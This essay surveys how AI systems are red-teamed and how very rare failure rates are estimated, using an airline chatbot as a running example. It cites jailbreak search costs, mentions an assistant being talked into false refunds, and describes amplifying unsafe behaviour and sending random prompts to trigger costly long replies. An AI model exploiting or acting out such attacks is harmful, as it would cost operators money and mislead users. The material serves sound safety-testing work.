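Red teaming goes back to the Prussian army's war games in the early 19th century, and its purpose was to question the assumptions behind a plan. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has become too narrow because companies mostly look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They want red teams to take part from a system's proposal until its retirement, and to begin by asking whether it needs AI at all. They also warn that red teaming is only for show if nobody fixes the problems it finds.

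Another common criticism is that red teaming is unrepresentative. Few customers behave like contestants with prize money at stake, and Williams and colleagues found that difficult prompts poorly predicted misbehaviour rates in ordinary traffic. Defenders can reply that red teaming is meant to prove that failures exist, not to measure how common they are. If one tester gets a $400 refund on a nonrefundable fare, the airline doesn't need a representative sample to know that its assistant can be talked into this and to add a check. To learn how often ordinary customers would cause the same failure, it can use replayed traffic or, for very rare outputs, a statistical estimate.

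This is a good reply to the criticism that red teaming is unrepresentative, but developers weaken it when they publish attack success rates to two decimal places. Those rates are still useful for comparing models under the same attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly for this reason, since contestants broke some models much more often than others. But a published rate of 0.05% is not the chance that an attack on a customer's own product will succeed.

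The objection that red teaming is too narrow still stands, because a red team can find failures only in the parts of the system it attacks. If it tests the assistant on a quiet server, it won't discover that the safety filter times out when a storm increases traffic, or that tired staff approve refunds they would normally question. An attacker who waits for a storm could exploit both failures.

Finding no failure is also much weaker evidence than finding one, because the result depends on how hard the team looked. FAR.AI measures this effort in dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", since the search used only techniques already public.

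For attacks, the cost of finding one is a more useful measure than a failure rate, because the airline can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. If a reusable way to get false refunds costs $58 to find and each refund is worth $400, the first refund covers the cost of the search. At $14,200, the attacker would need 36 refunds to break even, and the airline would have 35 chances to notice before then. The comparison doesn't work for attackers who want to cause harm and don't care about profit. It also assumes that each attacker searches alone, but once someone publishes a working attack, the next attacker pays almost nothing.

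## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

By the rule of three, the airline would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show that its assistant promises a false refund less than once in a million conversations. Replay can't show this either, since OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A red team might find the failure quickly but wouldn't learn how often customers will run into it. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate very low failure rates from a few hundred or a few thousand tests. Their methods get more information from each test than a pass or a fail, but they all depend on assumptions about failures that the testers haven't seen.

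This work began before chatbots. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict how likely an agent was to fail from given starting conditions, then tested the agent mostly from those with the highest predicted risk. In two experiments, they found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in very small language models, with random strings of text as inputs. They picked output tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. One approach searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Another records the model's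 internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial records. Both approaches beat random sampling, and the search did better. However, a search gives no useful estimate if it never finds a failing input. Wu and Hilton remain interested in recombination because it can work without one, provided that the two parts vary independently.

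### Elicitation probability

An input's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's sampled output shows a specified behaviour. If a customer's message gets a false refund promise in 3 of 10,000 runs, its elicitation probability is about 0.03%. The message would almost certainly pass a single run, so that run would not distinguish it from a message that never fails.

A system's overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability of the messages it receives. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every message causes a failure once in 10,000 runs, or that one message in 10,000 causes a failure every time.

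Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single run can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one reply at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1, where the model picks its words more randomly.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one run | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
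|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request the same whether it drew one harmful reply or 5,000, so it doesn't give failure rates. But it shows that most of the requests Llama-3.1-8B seemed to handle safely still had some chance of a harmful reply. It also shows a ten-point gap between the two models that tied at 1.6%.

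A language model judged the replies, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the tested model were perfectly safe. The judge's false-alarm rate seems to have been lower, since a rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge made many more mistakes on that model's replies.

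### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Most of them work at Anthropic. The method has five steps:

1. Draw test inputs at random from the same source as the inputs expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
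2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Rank the scores. Among 1,000 inputs, about one input in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Plot the logarithms of these shares against the ten highest scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, for example to the score that one input in 100,000 reaches, and convert that score back into a probability.

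The line in step 4 has the equation

ln(share of inputs with a higher score) = a × score + b

where a and b come from the fit. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, which gives a straight line on this scale.

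Suppose the airline measures 1,000 messages. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10^−6), and the highest is one in a thousand (10^−3). If we simplify by drawing the line through these two points, the exponent halves each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

| Number of messages | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 10^−3, or 0.1% |
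| 10,000 | 10^−1.5, or about 3% |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.75, or about 18% |

If the airline had run each of the 1,000 messages once, it would very probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, 100,000 messages will include one that fails nearly 20% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the sizes they tried, from 100 test queries upwards.

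They compared the line with a simpler forecast, a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries influence it as much as risky ones. The table shows the average error as a factor, so 47 means the forecast was on average 47 times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 47 | 235 |
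| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment | 19 | 330 |

The line also underestimated the highest probability less often than the bell curve did, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Underestimates give developers false confidence.

The method's forecasts come within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error is a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, even these errors were small in absolute terms. But a developer with only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

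To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any replies, but a real harmful reply can take many forms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such a reply.

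### When the test sample lacks a rare kind of input

The forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues varied only the number of inputs. But even a random sample from the right distribution can produce a misleading forecast. Suppose one in 5,000 messages to the airline comes from a passenger stranded by a storm, and the assistant handles these messages badly. A random sample of 1,000 messages will probably include none of them, so the ten highest scores will all come from other passengers' messages, and the line will describe only those.

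*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses three sources of error in these forecasts. A missing kind of input makes the forecast too low. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make it slightly too high. A curve in the data where the method assumes a straight line can push it either way.

They tried the method on real messages that WildChat marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues had reported underestimates only 34% of the time. Machine-written queries from one set of instructions are probably more alike than real users' messages, which would make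 them easier to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can solve the problem. They propose instead to train the model until forecasts from small samples match its results on large ones. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 without making the worst cases riskier. It also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts, but by less. The method requires a large collection of inputs that already includes the rare kinds, which a team surprised by a storm would not have had.

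### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each test input, and measuring a small one by repeated runs is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration by giving each output a weight:

weight = probability of the output under the original model / probability of the output under the altered model

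estimated elicitation probability = total weight of the failures / number of outputs sampled

Suppose the airline's assistant makes a false refund promise in reply to a certain message once in 10,000 runs, and an altered version of the model does so half the time. The team samples 500 replies from the altered version and finds 250 false promises. The original model is much less likely to write these replies, so their average weight is 0.0002. The weights add up to 250 × 0.0002, or 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 runs of the original model, the team would have had about a 5% chance of seeing any failures.

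Angell and colleagues make the altered model by recording the original's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it writes. The altered model produces few failures if the multiple is too small, and failures that the original would hardly ever write if it is too large. In the second case, almost all the weights are close to zero, so the estimate depends on a few outputs with large weights. They therefore mix in some of the original model's word choices, or return to the original after the first few tokens, and use a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

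The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in replies to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples most where failures were rarest. The accuracy of the lowest estimates is less certain because the researchers checked them against 10,000 direct samples, which contain only about one failure when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. They also left out requests for which the direct samples contained no failure.

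The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the model's developer could use it but the airline, which rents the model over the internet, couldn't. Testers also have to be careful with agents, because the method produces failures on purpose. If the altered assistant were connected to the real booking system, it could pay out false refunds.

### How rewording changes the estimate

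Because their estimates needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful reply. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguard. The rewordings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

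That example compares an average wording with the worst of many, and 10,000 samples are too few to check a rate of 1 in 8 million. But a rate of 28% is easy to confirm, and direct sampling found harmful replies sooner with the rewordings that had high estimates. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe. The airline would have to estimate many wordings of each refund request before it could claim that the assistant handles such requests safely.

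Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group would also have had some rewordings in the first. In deployment, customers bring requests that no tester thought of.

### Reversing the safety training

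A developer that trains a model to avoid a certain failure has two versions of it, one from before the training and one from after. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between them to estimate how rare the failure has become. They published the method in October 2026, and its name lists the steps:

1. Amplify: calculate how the training changed the probability of each next token, then apply that change in reverse, past the untrained version, until the failure becomes common.
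2. Locate: choose how far to go by measuring how much the amplified model's outputs differ from those of the untrained version. This needs no grading.
3. Estimate: grade one batch of about 1,000 amplified outputs, and use the failures in it to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the amplification decreases. Then extend that trend back to the real models.

In the paper's main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret values, and it fails if it uses an insecure comparison. A version 4.5 steps beyond the untrained one failed on 124 of 1,024 outputs, or 12%. The trained version is one step from the untrained one in the opposite direction, so it is 5.5 steps from the version that produced those failures. If each step divided the failure rate by five, the untrained version would fail on about 9 in 100,000 outputs and the trained version on about 2 in 100,000.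 Confirming such rates by direct sampling takes hundreds of thousands of outputs.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. They also calculated an importance-sampling estimate from each graded batch. Both kinds of estimate worked well on short pieces of code, where each failure takes a single form. On longer programs, the results depended on whether the amplified model failed in the same ways as the real one. The table shows four of the 12 estimates for longer programs, each divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

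| Share of the real model's failures that also appeared in the amplified batch | Extended trend | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the top row, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, because reweighting can't account for a kind of failure that never appears in the batch. The extended trend did better there, but it was about eight times too low in the second row and five times too high in the third. The left-hand column is known only after a direct count, so a tester who relies on one batch won't know which row applies. A large gap between the two estimates does show that at least one of them is wrong.

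This is the best-checked evidence for rates near 1 in 100,000, but it all comes from versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts and short coding tasks. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, so an outside tester could use it only on open models or with the developer's help.

### Multiplying probabilities through rising levels of severity

Subset simulation, a method that engineers introduced in 2001, divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If one test in ten reaches a moderate level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches a high level, then one in 100 reaches the high level:

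probability of severe failure = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × ... × P(severe failure, given the last level)

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models in a system called RARETRAP. Its main example is a model that writes or reasons at extreme length. A reply of 20,000 tokens takes about as much generation as 50 replies of 400 tokens, so even a few such long replies can use up capacity that other users need.

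For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies. They made small random changes to these to get 900 new prompts, accepting a change only if the reply was still longer than the shortest of the 100 replies. Then they again kept the 100 prompts with the longest replies and repeated the process.

| Set of 1,000 prompts | Share that reached the next level | Next level | Probability of reaching it |
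|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 10% | 878 tokens | 10% |
| Replies of at least 878 tokens | 10% | 1,719 tokens | 1% |
| Replies of at least 1,719 tokens | 10% | 8,118 tokens | 0.1% |
| Replies of at least 8,118 tokens | 33.5% | 20,000 tokens | 0.0335% |

The estimated probability is 3.35 in 10,000, based on 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the probability was 1.3%. In nearly all those cases, hidden reasoning used up the allowance and the user would have received no text.

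RARETRAP needs only prompts and replies, so the airline could use it on a rented model. However, the method requires a failure that can be measured by degree, as length can. A false refund promise is either present or absent, so the airline would have to invent a scale that rises as the assistant gets closer to making one.

These probabilities don't estimate how often users will meet such replies, because the test prompts are mostly strings of unrelated words that no passenger would write. RARETRAP makes each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model, so that it can change the prompt in small steps. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts for Claude.

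The choice of the second model also has a large effect. Nemotron Nano 9B reached the 20,000-token limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of prompts built from that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their results "controlled reference measures". They are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. For example, on prompts from the small Qwen model, two of the ten open models tested reached the limit less than 0.5% of the time, while Phi-4-reasoning reached it every time.

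Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates fell within the margin of error. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked this way.

Other researchers use the same idea inside the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a set of replies partway through and spend more of the remaining runs on those that look likely to end in failure. They sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, step through rising levels of the model's internal activity instead of changing the text. They warn that when failures are extremely rare, existing methods can return an estimate of zero or one that is consistently wrong.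 A developer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence that the model is safe.

### Grader errors at low failure rates

All these methods need a person or a program to recognise failures. Suppose the assistant fails once in 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies. In a million replies, the grader flags all 10 failures and about 1,000 acceptable replies. Only about 1% of the flagged replies are failures, and the share of replies flagged is about 100 times the true failure rate.

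For half of the replies it flags to be failures, the grader would have to be about 100,000 times as likely to flag a failure as an acceptable reply. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives the same kind of requirement for tools that predict violent crime. If 1% of people will commit such a crime, the tool must be 99 times as likely to flag one of them as to flag anyone else for half its flags to be right.

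The standard correction uses the grader's known error rates:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with a margin of error. The correction works well when failures are common. In the airline's case, however, the result depends on the tiny difference between the flagged share, 0.101%, and the false-alarm rate, 0.1%. If the team believed the false-alarm rate was 0.09%, its estimated failure rate would be 11 times too high. If it believed 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. To measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough, people would have to check about 10 million acceptable replies.

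Having people check only the 1,010 flagged replies would take much less work and would find the 10 real failures among them. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find failures that the grader missed. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), false alarms distort the measured rate of a rare event more than missed cases do. That holds for a grader that makes both kinds of mistake, but some graders rarely flag anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model grader that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a set of customer transactions and flagged nothing in one group of conversations. If a grader flags nothing and nobody knows how much it misses, its results can't be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

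Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem and can make it harder to notice. In the earlier example, each real failure has a weight of 0.0002. The 250 acceptable replies in the same batch have weights of about 2, because the original model writes such replies twice as often as the altered one. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 0.41%. The team should have a person read the flagged replies with the largest weights.

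The studies with the lowest failure rates mostly avoided graders that have to interpret replies. RARETRAP counts tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues used programs that check code. The airline could do the same for refunds by comparing the booking database with the fare rules. The airline has no such check for misleading sentences, so its estimates of very rare misleading answers will be much less reliable.

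### Heavy load and adaptive attackers

None of these studies measured failures under heavy load. They estimate how likely a model is to produce a certain output in response to a certain text, which doesn't capture conditions such as a slow booking database or an overloaded safety filter. The long replies that RARETRAP finds can contribute to heavy load, but the experiments didn't measure what happens to other users' requests.

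The statistics would work for load if the airline had a good simulator. The airline could simulate 1,000 days with random weather, traffic and staffing, keep the 100 days with the longest waits for a human, and vary those as RARETRAP varies prompts. Suppose 10% of days have a wait of at least 5 minutes, 10% of those reach 20 minutes, and 30% of those reach an hour. The airline would then expect a one-hour wait on 0.3% of days, or about once a year. To learn how often the assistant gives wrong answers on such days, the airline would also have to run conversations in the simulated conditions. The results would depend on the simulator's accuracy, and a simulator built from ordinary days may be wrong about how passengers behave on the worst ones.

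Adaptive attackers are a harder problem, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work. An elicitation probability can still help, because it shows what an attacker could achieve just by repeating a message. This is a minimum, since the attacker can also reword the message, and the rewordings Angell and colleagues tried sometimes raised the probability far more than repetition would. Even random prompts could be enough for some attacks. At a probability of 3.35 in 10,000, someone sending RARETRAP's prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need about 3,000 on average to find one that draws a 20,000-token reply, and could then send that prompt repeatedly.

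## Choosing and reporting the conditions tested

Even the best estimate of a failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. Engineers of telephone systems, driverless cars and ordinary software have developed systematic ways to choose those conditions, and AI teams can borrow from all of them.

### Operational profiles

An operational profile lists everything users do with a system and how often they do it. Musa (1999), who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a telephone service. Voice calls for customers without a pager make up 35% of its operations (18% answered and 17% unanswered), and fax calls make up 15%. A team that follows the profile tests each operation in proportion to its probability, so if time runs out, the most common operations have had the most testing. According to *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, a set of university slides from RIT, this approach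 is a much better guide to users' likely experience than the alternatives, but only if the profile is accurate.

Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argue in *An extended operational profile model* that a list of operations is too limited for most industrial software. For example, "change a booking" might make up 12% of the airline assistant's operations, but that entry is the same whether the booking database is fast or slow. The airline could write one profile for ordinary days and another for storm days, when booking changes might rise to 55%. It would need logs from earlier storms to write the second profile, and attackers won't follow either one.

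### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles can also limit what they have to test by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions an automated driving system is designed for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition of the term from the industry standard SAE J3016 and mentions limits on environment, location and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within one area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Its testers don't have to show that it can drive at night. According to ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, the domain determines which scenarios a vehicle may meet. For example, a shuttle on city routes may meet cyclists, while a system for dry motorways should not.

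Guidance from the University of York calls for evidence that the vehicle is safe within its limits, that it detects when it is outside them, and that it then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can reach a safe state by handing control to a human driver or by reducing the risk on its own, for instance by stopping. If the developer can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within its limits, they may have to tighten them.

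The airline might limit its assistant to English and Spanish, to bookings for up to nine passengers, and to times when the database responds within two seconds. Outside those limits, the assistant would stop changing bookings. On a quiet day it could hand the customer to a member of staff, but during a storm the wait for staff is two hours, so the airline would need another safe state, such as a web page where passengers can rebook themselves.

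A system can end up operating outside its stated limits. BSI (2023) uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the real conditions where a vehicle will drive, and notes that some of them may fall outside the design domain. The airline can't choose when a storm comes, and customers can write in Yoruba regardless of the stated limits. The team therefore has to test conditions just outside each limit to check that the assistant detects them and stops.

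### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures happen only when several conditions coincide. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), describes software that runs for months and then fails when usage jumps, possibly because new customers' records contain combinations of values that have never occurred before. A router may fail only with one protocol and only above a certain rate of traffic.

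Combinatorial testing looks for such failures without trying every combination. It relies on what NIST calls the interaction rule: most software failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. In a NASA application, a single factor triggered 67% of the failures, and one or two factors triggered 93%. A suite that includes every pair of values should therefore trigger most failures.

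The table applies a five-test design from NIST to the airline.

| Test | Demand | Database | Customer | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Fast | Honest | Short |
| 2 | Normal | Slow | Attacker | Long |
| 3 | Heavy | Fast | Attacker | Long |
| 4 | Heavy | Slow | Honest | Long |
| 5 | Heavy | Slow | Attacker | Short |

For any two columns, each of the four combinations of values appears in at least one row. Testing every combination of all four conditions would take 16 tests. However, no row combines heavy demand, a slow database, an attacker and a long conversation, so the suite would miss a failure that occurs only when all four are present.

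The saving is much larger with more factors. Suppose the airline adds the staff queue, the safety filter, the model version, the language, the type of request and the size of any attachment, and gives each of the ten factors three levels. There are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, but only 405 pairs of levels to cover, because there are 45 ways to choose two factors and nine combinations of levels for each choice. Each test covers 45 pairs, so the suite needs at least nine tests. The smallest suite that covers every pair has 14, as Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*.

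Covering every group of three levels takes at most 45 tests. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, give that figure for 14 three-level factors, and the same design works for ten if the team ignores four of its columns. According to NIST, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

v^t × log n

where v is the number of levels, t is the number of factors covered together, and n is the total number of factors. Adding a factor is therefore cheap. Going from three levels to six takes about four times as many tests to cover pairs and eight times as many to cover groups of three.

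A team can also check the coverage of an existing test suite, as Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues propose in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*. If all the airline's test conversations ran with normal demand, a fast database and no staff queue, three of the ten factors never changed. The suite can cover at most 255 of the 405 pairs, or 63%, no matter how many conversations the team adds under the same three conditions.

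Each test of a language model also needs to be run repeatedly. If a pair of conditions makes the assistant fail 10% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. Running each of the 14 tests 30 times, or 420 runs in total, reduces the chance of missing it to about 4%. By the rule of three, the team would need 300 runs of each test without a failure, or 4,200 in total, to show that the failure rate in each is below 1%.

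A team that tests demand only at 50%, 90% and 120% of capacity will miss a failure that begins at 200%. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that covering only pairs of factors may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that in several studies, covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but this is not guaranteed.

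This evidence comes from ordinary software, such as medical devices and web browsers. The interaction rule may not hold for language models, which can fail on a particular wording that doesn't correspond to any factor on the team's list. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial tests of neural networks have aimed at diversity and coverage, and have not predicted how combined conditions change a model's behaviour. *M³-Test* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, therefore judges a test suite by the failures it exposes. It runs a complete set of combinations as a reference, then checks which of those failures a smaller suite would have found. The airline could do the same with three or four factors before relying on a small suite for all ten.

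### How BenchRisk scores coverage

A team that uses someone else's benchmark has to judge which conditions it covers. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, built a scoring system, BenchRisk, for this kind of judgement. They studied the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 mitigations, or steps a benchmark's makers can take to reduce these risks.

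Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, which the researchers set by expert judgement. The risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it, a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. Restricting these runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas and converts them to a scale on which 100 means the benchmark has dealt with every known risk.

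Scores for "comprehensiveness", the area closest to coverage, ranged from 8 to 59, with a median of about 44. AIR-BENCH, the source of Broadwater's safety prompts, scored 43, and the maths benchmark GSM8K scored 17. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no mitigation for a task definition too broad to cover reasonably well. Scores for longevity, or how well a benchmark stays useful over time, were mostly lower. Twenty benchmarks scored 11 or less, largely because researchers publish their test items so that others can repeat the work.

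McGregor and colleagues point out that any benchmark could get a high comprehensiveness score by limiting its claims to what its items cover, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that a benchmark covers 59% of real use. A suite of fine-weather conversations could score well if its makers described it as a test of fine weather only. This rule is sensible because an airline using the suite would then know that it had to test storm conversations itself.

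The scores also depend on who assigns them. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations. Some of the researchers had helped to create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which had the highest average score. The list of failure modes is based partly on problems they met while building AILuminate and its predecessor, and they acknowledge this may favour the benchmarks they studied first.

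### A report by condition

The airline could report its own results in a table like this one, in which all the figures are invented. The upper limits are at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Share of use | Runs | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in English | 94% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | Minor |
| Ordinary requests in other languages | 5% | 600 | 6 | 2.0% | Minor |
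| Model service at 120% of capacity, fast database | 0.6% | 300 | 30 | 13% | Serious |
| Heavy load with a slow database and a staff queue | 0.3% | 0 | Untested | Unknown | Serious |
| Attack under normal load | 0.09% | 100 | 50 | 59%, for these attacks only | Serious |
| Attack under heavy load | 0.01% | 0 | Untested | Unknown | Serious |

Dividing 89 failures by 4,000 runs would give the airline a failure rate of 2.2%, which mostly reflects how many hard tests it chose to run. Weighting the tested conditions by their share of use gives about 0.25%. The untested conditions make up another 0.31% of use, so the overall failure rate could be from 0.25% to 0.56%, before allowing for chance variation in the test results. This range assumes the usual mix of requests. In the hours after a storm, most requests could fall in the fourth row, where the airline has no results.

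Leaving out the untested rows would make the report look complete, and entering zero failures for them would be worse. The airline should also state the model version, the grader and what counts as a failure. For attacks, it should add the number of tries and the attackers' level of access. Each upper limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so in a table with 20 tested conditions, one of the limits could easily be too low.

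A single coverage score can hide an important gap. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing AI agents, multiplies five coverage scores together and takes the fifth root. One of the five is the share of the intended models that the team has tested. If any of the five is zero, the overall score is also zero, which is an improvement on an ordinary average. But suppose the airline has tested its main model and not the smaller fallback model that many passengers will get during a storm. Its model coverage is 50%, but if the other four scores are perfect, its overall score is still 87%.

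### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign it and whose models could pose systemic risks agree to test those models with at least the skill of likely attackers, and to keep monitoring them after release. The tests should also match the model's expected use, including the tools it can call. These terms call for adversarial tests, but a developer could probably satisfy them with tests in which the tools always respond quickly. The terms apply to the model's developer, so they don't cover how the airline should test an assistant built on the model.

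The safety frameworks that large AI developers publish mostly concern severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These frameworks would not usually cover an assistant that gives stranded passengers wrong information.

Rules for automated vehicles are more concrete. ISO's *Road Vehicles* standard sets requirements for how developers describe an operational design domain, which should make it easier to compare the conditions a company has tested with the conditions its vehicles will drive in. But a company could still meet California's mileage requirement without testing during a blackout.

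### Dividing a limited test budget

Some of the money spent on testing every condition will go on events that may never happen. A company could reasonably object that it can't afford to test everything in the table thoroughly, especially the conditions that need a full-sized service.

It can, however, spend more on the conditions where failures would do the most harm. Laurie Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a software engineering tutorial, recommends dividing test cases and test time according to both how often people use each operation and how critical it is. Statistics offers an exact rule for estimating the expected cost of failures as precisely as possible:

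number of tests in a condition ∝ share of use × cost of a failure × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the failure rate in the condition, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The table shows 1,000 tests divided using the shares and failure rates from the airline's first breakdown, with a failure costing $10 in ordinary use, $200 under heavy load and $400 under attack.

| Condition | Tests in proportion to use | Tests by the formula |
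|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 990 | 297 |
| Heavy load | 9 | 513 |
| Attack | 1 | 190 |

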